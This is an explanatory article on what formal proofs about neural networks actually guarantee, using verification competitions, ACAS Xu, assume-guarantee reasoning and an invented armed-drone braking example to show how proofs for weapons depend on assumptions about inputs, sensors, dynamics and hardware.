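# Environment, sensor and hardware assumptions behind neural network proofs for fielded weapons

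## What is proved when a neural network is formally verified?

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it behaves in a stated way for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody thought to test. Testing is weaker because running a network on ten thousand images shows only how it did on those images. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) likewise states that testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, though they remain crucial where failures have severe consequences.

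Most public proofs about neural networks concern civil aircraft, cars and research benchmarks. Proofs are attractive for weapons because nobody can test a missile or an armed drone against every scene it may meet. But such a proof is always a conditional guarantee, meaning that it shows a system behaves in a stated way provided that listed assumptions hold. An assumption is a condition on the world, the model or the hardware that the proof takes as given, and an opponent on a battlefield has a strong incentive to break it.

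### Functions, sets and verifiers

A trained neural network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one for each class of object. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) defines the network as a chain of simpler functions called layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

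A formal proof about a neural network shows that the network has a precisely stated behaviour, called a property. The property nearly always has the form "if the input x lies in this set, the output f(x) lies in that set". The first set is called the input set, and it is the bounded range of inputs that the proof covers.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in the input set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this task as a search for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output violates the property. The search can end with a proof that no counterexample exists, a counterexample, or a timeout.

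A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it is given. Soundness matters most to anyone relying on a proof, since an incomplete tool only leaves some questions open. For ReLU networks with suitably simple conditions an exact answer is possible, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, but tools often compute bounds instead, which are certain to enclose the true outputs and take less computation. The exact problem is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, and every known method can need time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

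### A proof small enough to do by hand

An example is a network with two inputs, a and b, and one neuron that outputs max(0, 2a − b). The input set is all a and b between 0 and 1, and the property to be proved is that the output never exceeds 2.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest verification method, runs the calculation on whole ranges instead of single numbers. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a lies between 0 and 2, and −b lies between −1 and 0. Their sum lies between −1 and 2. The ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This proves the bound for every one of the infinitely many pairs in the set.

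If a = 3 and b = 0, the output is 6. The theorem is still true, because a = 3 lies outside the input set it covers. The network computes 6 the same way it would compute 1, and produces no warning that the input is outside the set.

Adding a second neuron shows why verifiers need more than interval arithmetic. Suppose the new neuron computes max(0, b − 2a) and the network outputs the sum of the two neurons. The output is then the distance between 2a and b, which still never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic bounds the original neuron by 2 and the new one by 1, then adds these to get 3, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons can never both be positive. The method is sound here but incomplete, since it fails to prove that the output never exceeds 2.

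The solution is to split the problem into two cases. Where 2a is at least b, the added neuron outputs zero and the total is at most 2. Where 2a is less than b, the original neuron outputs zero and the total is at most 1. Programmers call this branch and bound, and the best verifiers combine it with bounds much tighter than intervals give. Each neuron can double the number of cases, which is why verification can take exponential time.

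### What kinds of property people prove

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties into geometric, domain-specific and "hyper" properties. The standard geometric property is local robustness, which means that for every input within a small distance of a given one, the output barely changes or the predicted class stays the same. Hyper-properties extend such requirements to all inputs, not just those near known examples.

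Domain-specific properties come from people who know what a network's inputs and outputs represent. For example, engineers who designed ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the field's oldest benchmark, wrote properties for its networks. These networks take five measurements of the encounter with an intruding aircraft, such as distance, angles and speeds, and choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Under Property 3, if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

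That works because "directly ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges for five numbers, whereas "this image contains a tank" cannot be written as ranges for thousands of pixels. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will encounter, so people approximate them with small regions around examples in a dataset. A robustness proof for a photograph of a truck therefore covers only slight variations of that photograph, not the same truck from another angle, and it does not establish that the original label was right.

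### How far verifiers reach in 2026

The best public measure of what verification tools can do is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 cases in the main track. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, settled 3,108.

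The 94% flatters the field a little. Almost a third of the cases come from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, which the winner cleared completely. Its results elsewhere vary a good deal:

| Task | Network parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
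| Photo classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs (binarized networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

ACAS Xu queries once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winning tool proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third of the cases open on transformers about two thousand times smaller. These success rates also don't predict how a verifier would perform on a new network, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove the easy cases beforehand.

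Training a network to be provably robust also reduces its accuracy, even with small images and small disturbances. Kaulen trained image classifiers with current methods for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly and was provably robust on 66% when each pixel value could shift by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for shifts of up to 8 steps, labelled 57% correctly and was provably robust to shifts of that size on 35%.

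The verifier's answer may also be wrong. The competition organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. These counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' checks, so they do not show how many proofs were unsound. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and can return "proved" when it has found no violation; its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

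ACT returned "proved" for all 200 transformer properties, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for these properties, or some of its proofs may be wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores. A tool that refutes a property supplies an input that anyone can run through the network, but a "proved" verdict in this competition includes nothing that others can check. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

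### The network and the loop around it

All of these results concern a network by itself, but in a guided weapon the network is one part of a cycle called a closed loop. A sensor turns the scene into data, the network turns the data into an estimate or a command, and a controller turns that into movements of fins or rotors. In some designs the network is itself the controller. The vehicle then moves, the target may move too, and the sensor produces new data from the changed scene.

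A proof of Property 3 of ACAS Xu establishes that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches head-on. It does not establish that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how quickly the vehicle turns and what the intruder does, neither of which is part of the network.

To prove something about the loop, an analyst needs a plant model, which is a set of equations representing the physical vehicle and its surroundings. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies this approach to aircraft collision avoidance. The method starts from a set of possible states, bounds what the network can output anywhere in that set, and uses the equations to bound where the vehicle can be one step later. It repeats this step to produce a sequence of sets, each deliberately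 overestimated so that it includes every reachable state. If none of the sets overlaps the collision zone, no collision can happen in the model. Julian and Kochenderfer state that the guarantee holds given a bounded model of the dynamics.

Closed-loop proofs work at a much smaller scale. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister competition with four tools and 12 problems. In one problem, a car follows another that brakes, and for the next five seconds the follower must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. The follower's starting speed is between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and receives the speeds and distance directly as numbers, without a camera. In the competition's aircraft problem, the intruder holds a constant horizontal course.

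### Weapons on the public record

Weapons developers use neural networks to detect vehicles, aircraft or people in camera, infrared or radar data. They also use them for final guidance, where the weapon tracks a chosen target and steers itself over the last stretch, sometimes after jamming has cut the radio link. Networks also help with navigation, for instance by matching the ground below to stored images when satellite signals fail, and they help drones avoid obstacles and one another.

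Verification research is most developed for collision avoidance. For object detection, the closest problem in VNN-COMP uses a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used detector, on 52-by-52-pixel images. The property to be proved is that at least one of the detector's boxes still detects the same object when the image changes slightly. The competition's winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Searches of the open literature found no formal proof about a neural network in a fielded weapon. The searches were incomplete, especially on target recognition, and companies or ministries may hold such work in secret. A 2025 opinion article in Defense One called for extending mathematically proven software to AI in modern warfare, which suggests that its author also thought this had not yet been done. The US military does fund verification research. Ladner and colleagues, for example, acknowledge funding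 from the Air Force and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The nearest case is *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Hebrew University and the Israeli arms manufacturer Elbit Systems, but it concerns forest fires. The team studied an airborne infrared system in which one network proposes suspicious spots and another scores them. They describe the system in one place as under consideration for use on aircraft and in another as already deployed. They added artificial fire signals to recorded infrared backgrounds and asked whether a stronger signal could ever score lower than the original one. Verification tools settled every such query in under five minutes. The property still allows the score to rise and then dip as the fire grows, provided that it never falls below its starting value, and each query covers only one background and one fire pattern. A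 property about sensor blur was substantially harder to verify.

Infrared sensors on weapons also have to find a faint hot point against clutter, so the methods may well apply to them. The results apply only to the networks and recordings studied. The same is true of the results for two Boeing systems that *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* examines with a verifier called Venus.

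Buyers will also see the word "proof" used in a cryptographic sense. Defense and Munitions carried an announcement that Lagrange Labs had become an approved supplier to Raytheon, maker of the Patriot air-defence system, with a product that attaches cryptographic proofs to AI outputs. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but it is equally valid if the model has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher.

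These distinctions matter legally because states party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons, and a manufacturer may offer a proof as evidence. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take precautions to spare civilians. A commander who relies on the same proof needs to know whether it covers that day's conditions.

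## What does a guarantee say when its assumptions are false?

A conditional guarantee is still a true theorem when its assumptions are false, but it then gives no information about whether the weapon will behave well or badly.

In an invented example, an armed drone must not hit a protected building such as a hospital. A camera and a neural network estimate the distance to the building, and the drone brakes as hard as it can once the estimate falls to 40 metres. The property to prove is that the drone stops before it reaches the building.

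The proof needs four numbers: the largest error in the estimate (e), the highest speed (v), the longest delay before the brakes act (t) and the weakest deceleration they deliver (a). If the estimate is too long by e, the true distance at the decision to brake is only 40 − e. The drone covers v·t before the brakes act, and another v²/(2a) while it slows to a halt. It therefore stops short if

e + v·t + v²/(2a) < 40.

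With an error of 5 m, a speed of 20 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 8 m/s², the sum is 5 + 4 + 25 = 34 metres, so the drone stops at least 6 metres short.

Real proofs have the same form. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general version of the drone's formula using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software and physical motion. This version adds terms for a robot that accelerates during the delay and for obstacles that move. If the robot holds its speed and the obstacle stands still, the general formula reduces to the drone's.

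### Proving the parts separately

The drone calculation assumed the 5-metre error, so somebody still has to show that the camera and network achieve it. This approach is called assume-guarantee reasoning, which means proving one part of a system under an assumption about the rest, then showing separately that the rest meets the assumption.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the basic statement as a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ of an assumption, a component and a property. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For the drone, M is the braking controller together with the airframe, A is "the estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres", and P is "the drone stops before the building". The calculation above proves this triple if the speed, delay and braking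 figures in M are right.

The rule for combining proofs is then:

from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

Here M₂ is the camera and network, ∥ means that the two parts run together, and "true" in place of an assumption means that nothing is assumed. M₂ satisfies A in any environment, so the combined system satisfies A. Any system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P, so the combined system satisfies P. Proving that M₂ satisfies A is called discharging the assumption.

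The result is unconditional only in the sense that no assumption remains between the two parts. The theorem is still about M₁ and M₂ as the analyst described them.

For camera-based systems, the proof about M₂ is usually missing. Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer along a taxiway. They could analyse the controller and the aircraft's movement, but they judged a comparable proof about the camera and network infeasible. The network was too complex, and nobody had a precise mathematical model of the camera or of changing light. They instead computed the weakest assumption that the network would have to meet for the guarantee to hold, and proposed checking it while the aircraft moves.

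Longer chains work the same way. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) divided a car's automatic emergency brake into three parts. The perception system must report the distance to the car ahead within a stated error, the controller must command full braking when that distance is dangerously short, and the brakes must then slow the car by a stated amount. They proved the controller's part with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. For the brakes, they assumed a 99% probability of adequate slowing, reasoning that separate tests could establish it.

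A proof's conclusion gets weaker with each probabilistic guarantee it relies on. If two parts each meet their requirements with a probability of at least 99%, the probability that both do is at least 98%, because in the worst case their chances of failure add up. With ten such parts, the guaranteed probability would be only 90%.

### Why a false assumption leaves the theorem true

Every triple has the logical form "if A, then P". Such a statement is false in only one situation, when A holds and P does not. For the drone there are four possibilities:

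| | Error at most 5 m | Error above 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Drone stops short | Statement true | Statement true |
| Drone hits the building | Statement false | Statement true |

The proof rules out only the cell marked "false". In the right-hand column the statement is vacuously true, which means it is true only because its condition is false. If smoke produces a 15-metre error and the drone flies into the hospital, the theorem still holds, and the manufacturer can truthfully say so.

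Vacuous truth can also distort test results. In the framework of Vin and colleagues, a simulated run satisfies a requirement if the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 approaches by the drone. The drone stops in all 700 runs where the error is at most 5 metres, but crashes in 200 of the 300 where the error is larger. The requirement "if the error is at most 5 metres, the drone stops" is still satisfied in all 1,000 runs, so readers need to know how often the assumption held as well as the 100% success rate.

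*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) describes a worse problem, which arises when a computer constructs a program from a specification. Any program that makes "if A, then P" true counts as a solution, so the computer may produce one that behaves arbitrarily once A fails. The paper's example is an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st appears, a program that meets its specification may stop serving any planes. Ignoring the extra plane, or responding a little more slowly to all of them, would be better, but the specification doesn't favor either over stopping service altogether.

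A program may even cause its own assumption to fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises that the team will win if none of its players gets hurt, and then injures one of them. In one of their formal examples, a program must answer each request promptly, assuming that requests keep arriving and that nobody repeats a request before getting an answer. The program can satisfy this specification by never answering. The environment then cannot keep sending requests without repeating one, so the assumption fails and the program has no further obligations.

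The remedy is to also specify the case where the assumptions are false. In the emergency-braking example, the perception system takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The third reading comes from a camera with a neural network, which has no guarantee. When both guaranteed readings are within the permitted error, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. In rain the laser's guarantee no longer applies, so this argument fails. Vin and colleagues therefore proved accuracy for the conditions where both guarantees apply and tested the other conditions, including bad weather, in simulation.

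### Breaking the drone's assumptions one at a time

The drone will not necessarily crash if an assumption is false. The table below gives the worst case for each change to the drone's numbers. The impact speeds follow from the distance left when the brakes begin to act.

| Change | Sum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 m | Stops 6 m short |
| Braking falls to 6 m/s² | 42.3 m | Hits at 5.3 m/s |
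| Error grows to 15 m | 44.0 m | Hits at 8 m/s |
| Delay grows to 0.6 s | 42.0 m | Hits at 5.7 m/s |
| Error grows to 8 m | 37.0 m | Stops 3 m short |
| Error 8 m, delay 0.3 s, braking 7.5 m/s² | 40.7 m | Hits at 3.2 m/s |

Errors of 8 metres and 15 metres both break the assumption, but the drone still stops when the error is 8 metres. The original theorem covers neither case, so telling them apart requires a new calculation with the new error value.

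Even a sum above 40 does not mean that a particular flight will crash, because e is the largest possible error and the actual error may be smaller. If braking falls to 6 m/s² but the estimate is exact, the drone needs 37.3 metres and stops in time. The proof no longer applies in these conditions, and whether the drone stops in time depends on facts the proof does not cover.

In the last row, an error of 8 metres, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7.5 m/s² would each be harmless alone, but together they use up more than the 6-metre margin. A manufacturer who reports that the drone tolerates each failure separately has therefore not shown that it tolerates all three at once. The failures may well occur together, because a cold, wet day could both blur the camera and weaken the motors.

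### From the model to the world

An assumption can be false even if every number in the proof is right, because the equations may not describe the vehicle. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate the guarantee that a proof establishes about a model from the guarantee that people want about a real system. Their central formula is, in words:

(guarantee on the model) and (assumption) ⇒ (guarantee in the world).

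An assumption links the model to the world. The model includes the equations and whatever went into building them, such as training data. The world consists of the physical system and the conditions it meets. One example is the assumption that the network's inputs in operation follow the same statistical distribution as its training data, which nobody can check by looking at the model alone.

Assume-guarantee reasoning cannot remove this last assumption, because mathematics can compare one model with another but not with a physical drone. Mitsch and colleagues write of their own robots that formal verification can find errors in a model or show that it has none, but cannot show whether the model is realistic. Showing that requires measurements. Simulation does not remove the assumption either. Vin and colleagues state that their test results hold for the simulated system, and they leave the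 difference between simulation and reality to future work.

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller designed to keep a heavy truck a safe distance behind another vehicle. The controller was provably safe under a model that assumed the truck accelerates or brakes exactly as commanded, and it kept its distance in simulation. But the real truck consistently came too close when the vehicle ahead braked hard.

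The proof was correct, but the truck's engine and brakes lagged behind the commands, so the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s². When the team added this difference to the simulation, the simulated truck failed too. Testing the model against the real vehicle would have exposed the problem, but rechecking the proof could not have.

Li and colleagues also surveyed the assumptions researchers write down. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and safety checks during operation, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They tagged each assumption by subject, often with more than one tag. Of the 637 tags, 53.8% concerned modelling, 19.0% external constraints such as the environment and other agents, and 18.7% physical matters such as actuators, timing and starting conditions. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception.

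That last share is low for systems that depend on accurate sensing. The method may partly explain this. The researchers coded the assumptions by hand, and they warn that their broad tag for abstraction may include assumptions that belonged under sensing. They also left out security, scheduling and interaction with humans, all of which matter for weapons. The figures describe what academics publish, and a manufacturer's internal documents may be more complete. Still, any proof about a system that relies on sensors needs assumptions about them, so a reviewer who finds none stated should suspect that the author left them out.

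The survey ends with four recommendations for reporting, and each would expose something in the drone's proof:

- **Starting conditions.** Authors should state whether a guarantee depends on where the system starts, describe the permitted starting states and show how sensitive the result is to them. The drone's proof takes for granted that the building comes into view before the estimate falls to 40 metres. If the drone rounds a hill and first detects the hospital at an estimated 30 metres, the true distance may be 25 metres, and it needs 29 to stop.
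- **Sensing and perception.** Authors should state limits on noise, delay and missing data, along with minimum detection rates for objects that matter to safety. A bound on the distance error is worthless if the network fails to detect the hospital at all.
- **The neural network.** Authors should report properties such as calibration errors, the limits of the operating domain, or a bound on how sharply the output can change with the input. "The drone uses a neural network" conveys none of this.
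- **Uncertainty.** Authors should separate the risk on each run from the risk that their data misled them. "The error never exceeds 5 metres" is much stronger than "the error stays below 5 metres on at least 99.9% of approaches, and we have 99% confidence in that figure". A test campaign can support only a claim of the weaker sort.

Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold, but their formula makes it a sufficient one. The difference matters for the drone with an 8-metre error, because the argument as written required the 5-metre limit but the drone could stop without meeting it.

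### Keeping some information after a failure

The simplest protection is a margin, and a margin is more useful if the proof comes as a formula. If the manufacturer supplies only the sentence "the drone stops if the error is at most 5 metres", the user has no guarantee when the error is 8 metres. With the inequality, the user can insert the 8 and obtain a new guarantee in seconds. Mitsch and colleagues proved their formulas with symbols in place of numbers so that one proof would cover every choice of speed, delay and braking power.

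The inequality also gives a limit for each assumption. If the other assumptions hold, the drone still stops short with any error below 11 metres, any delay below 0.5 seconds, or any braking above about 6.5 m/s². These limits are more informative than the original figures, but they don't help a user who can't tell that the error has grown to 8 metres.

Assumptions about human behaviour have no such numbers, but analysts can still measure how much deviation a guarantee tolerates. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) represents the expected behaviour of a system's surroundings as a diagram of permitted steps, then computes which extra steps can be added without violating the property.

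They applied this to two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and its successor the Therac-25, which gave several patients fatal overdoses. The property to be proved was that an X-ray beam fires only when the flattener, a protective part, is in place. An ordinary proof of this property succeeds for both machines, but it assumes that the operator selects a mode, presses "enter", waits for the "beam ready" message and then fires.

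The larger analysis shows a difference in safety between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. If the operator selects the electron beam, moves back up the screen and quickly switches to X-rays, the Therac-20 remains safe because a hardware interlock blocks the beam until the flattener has moved. The Therac-25 had no such interlock and could fire too early. Meira-Góes and colleagues knew about the accidents when they built their models, so the analysis did not predict them. It does show that two systems with identical conditional guarantees can differ fatally once someone departs from the assumption. The method's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the models, which limits its practical use.

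A guarantee can also weaken gradually. The drone's inequality is equivalent to a guarantee that the drone stops at least 40 − e − v·t − v²/(2a) metres from the building. Each extra metre of error reduces this clearance by one metre, and each extra tenth of a second of delay reduces it by two. Once the clearance reaches zero, the impact speeds in the table apply. This gradual weakening may be some comfort with an unarmed drone, but a collision at 5 m/s could still be disastrous if the drone carries explosives.

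Control engineers call one version of this idea input-to-state safety. An early paper, *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), requires a system to stay close to its safe region when disturbances are small. Alan and colleagues used it to repair their truck controller, where the disturbance is the mismatch between commanded and actual acceleration. They proved a limit on how far the truck's gap could fall below the required minimum for a given disturbance. In the simplest design, that limit grows with the square of the disturbance, so doubling the mismatch quadruples the limit.

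Such guarantees can be too weak to use. With one choice of settings, the proof allowed the gap to fall 40.5 metres below the minimum, although in tests the gap stayed at least 22 metres above the minimum. A refined design cut the permitted shortfall to 4.38 metres, and in tests the truck kept 0.35 metres more than the minimum. But the required gap is 2 metres when both vehicles have stopped, so even the refined guarantee does not rule out a collision. Across nine choices of settings, the truck broke the original requirement in four and never broke the weakened one.

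The refined guarantee also assumes a maximum disturbance. Alan and colleagues saw a disturbance of about 4 m/s² in their test runs and designed for 4.5. If worn brakes or an icy road produced 6 m/s², the 4.38-metre figure would no longer apply. The general formula would still give a weaker bound, but calculating it would require knowing the new disturbance.

Others want the specification itself to let guarantees weaken gradually. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper about agents based on language models, proposes contracts in which a limited breach of an assumption weakens the guarantee at most proportionally. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) covers controllers generated automatically from logical rules. When the environment does something the rules had excluded, the method adds this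 behaviour to the assumptions and weakens the guarantees just enough that a controller can still be generated. In the paper's case studies, this worked better than deleting the broken assumptions and the guarantees that no controller could still meet.

All of these methods work only if the loss really is gradual. Stopping distance changes smoothly with speed and braking, so a small breach has only a small effect. A neural network's output may change abruptly, because a slight change in an image can switch its answer from "hospital" to "no building". The drone then has no distance estimate at all, rather than one whose error has grown from 5 metres to 8. It never begins to brake, so the 6-metre margin makes no difference.

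## What does a proof assume about inputs, movement and the enemy?

A proof about a guided vehicle applies only if the network's inputs lie in the set the proof's author chose, the vehicle moves as the equations describe, and everyone else nearby stays within stated limits. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-documented example because researchers have published its networks, properties and failures.

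### The input set of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu began as a huge table of rules for turning away from another aircraft, called the intruder. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists seven inputs. Five of them, shown in the table below, go into a network. The other two, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of 45 networks runs.

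Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The benchmark expresses this as ranges for the five numbers, with angles in radians:

| Input | Property 3 | Operating range | Property 3 after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Bearing of intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 | −π to π | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
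| Relative heading of intruder | 3.10 to π | −π to π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |

This input set fills about one part in 40 million of the operating range by volume, which shows how little one property covers. The fraction is not the probability that a real encounter falls in the set, because real encounters don't spread evenly over the range. If the intruder is 2,000 feet away, or both aircraft are flying at 200 feet per second, the network could advise "clear of conflict" without contradicting the proof.

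Even at the lowest speeds the set allows, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second and will meet in less than a second. The strongest turn ACAS Xu can command, 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Bak and Tran define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft at the same altitude coming within 500 feet of each other. If these aircraft are at the same altitude, they will therefore have a near collision whatever the network advises. A proof of Property 3 shows that the network detects the danger, but not that its advice can still prevent a near collision.

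### From feet and seconds to scaled numbers

The last column of the table gives the numbers a verifier works with. Software converts each measurement before the network receives it. For distance, it subtracts 19,791 feet and divides the result by 60,261. The software also picks the advisory with the lowest of the network's five output scores.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between the scaled numbers a network works on and the quantities people care about. Closing it requires proving that the network has the required property on scaled numbers, that any network with that property behaves correctly in feet and seconds once the conversions are added, and that this behaviour is enough for the larger program to meet its own requirement. A neural network verifier proves only the first of these. Cordeiro and colleagues found only one specification language,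 Vehicle, that helps translate between scaled numbers and real units.

Small mistakes in the conversion can make a correct proof irrelevant. Suppose a sensor reports a distance of 500 metres as "500" to software that expects feet. The true distance is 1,640 feet, which lies inside the input set of Property 3, but the network receives −0.320, which lies outside it. The output can also be misread. ACAS Xu follows the lowest score, while VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend, follows the highest. If a programmer used the wrong convention, the system would recommend the option the network rated worst, even though the proof about the scores would still be valid.

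A proof can cover one heading and miss a nearly identical one because of how angles are numbered. Relative headings of 3.13 and −3.13 radians describe mirror-image encounters, both within a degree of head-on. Property 3 covers 3.13 but not −3.13, because its range stops at π. The two headings are near opposite ends of the network's input range for heading, so the network may respond to them differently.

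### The equations that stand for the aircraft

Bak and Tran use one of the simplest plant models:

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u.

x and y give the aircraft's position, v is its speed, θ is its heading, and a prime means "rate of change". Every second the network chooses an advisory, which sets the turn rate u to −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A real aircraft must roll into a turn, but the modelled one reaches its full turn rate at once. It also flies at constant speed, with perfect sensors and no wind.

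Other models include some of what this one leaves out. In the cruise-control problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a car's acceleration a follows the commanded acceleration c according to a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v². The last term represents air drag at speed v. The other terms make the acceleration lag behind the command, completing about 63% of a commanded change after half a second. The truck controller in the previous section failed on the road because its proof left out this kind of lag.

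A plant model may also need to include a disturbance, such as wind, with a stated limit. One competition problem adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001 to a small vehicle's acceleration. The error is far too small to represent weather. The competition's "airplane" benchmark sets both mass and gravitational acceleration to 1 and merges the aerodynamic forces into the forces that the controller commands. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing verification tools, but a proof about the benchmark is not evidence about a real aeroplane.

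The control period, the time between one command and the next, can by itself determine whether a system meets its requirement. Three tools proved that a network updating its command every 0.05 seconds swings a pendulum into the required range within half a second. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the same network with faster feedback, responding continuously, and found a starting position from which the pendulum arrives too late. If a weapon's processor runs the network at a different rate from the one in the proof, the proof no longer applies.

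Sometimes the plant model is itself a neural network. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark for stabilising a small quadrotor in which a network trained to approximate the equations of flight replaces them. This makes the problem easier for verifiers, but somebody then has to show how closely the network matches the equations and how closely the equations match the aircraft.

### Moving a set of states forward

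Reachability analysis, which Julian and Kochenderfer applied to collision avoidance, computes the set of possible states one control period at a time. These sets tend to grow even when the vehicle is well controlled. Suppose a drone starts within 1 metre of its planned path. Each second, a network measures the sideways error p and commands a correction of −p/2, while a gust pushes the drone up to 0.1 metres in either direction. The new error is p − p/2 plus the gust, so the largest possible error halves each second and then grows by 0.1 metres.

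A crude tool bounds the parts separately. It finds that p lies between −1 and 1, and that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It then adds these ranges as if the drone could be 1 metre to the right and still receive a command to move further right. The bound therefore grows by half each second, plus the gust:

| Seconds | Largest possible error | Crude bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
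| 1 | 0.60 m | 1.60 m |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 2.50 m |
| 3 | 0.30 m | 3.85 m |
| 10 | 0.20 m | 69.00 m |

The crude bound is sound, since the drone never leaves it, but it is useless after ten seconds. Better tools track how the command depends on the position, which removes most of the error in this example. They still approximate curved sets with simpler shapes, and each approximation adds a little extra space that carries into the next step. Splitting the starting set into small pieces helps, but each added dimension multiplies the number of pieces.

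The 2026 competition results show the same pattern. In one problem, a quadrotor starts up to 0.4 metres from a reference point in each direction, with similar uncertainty in its velocity, and must climb to a set height within five seconds. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach produced a proof only when each starting range was cut to a hundredth of its width.

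On a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues write that the set of states CORA computed "explodes over time", and no tool settled the problem. For a pole balanced on a cart, where the network gives 50 commands a second, CORA's proof covers a starting set with sides 40% of the intended length. Because the set has four dimensions, this is under 3% of the intended volume.

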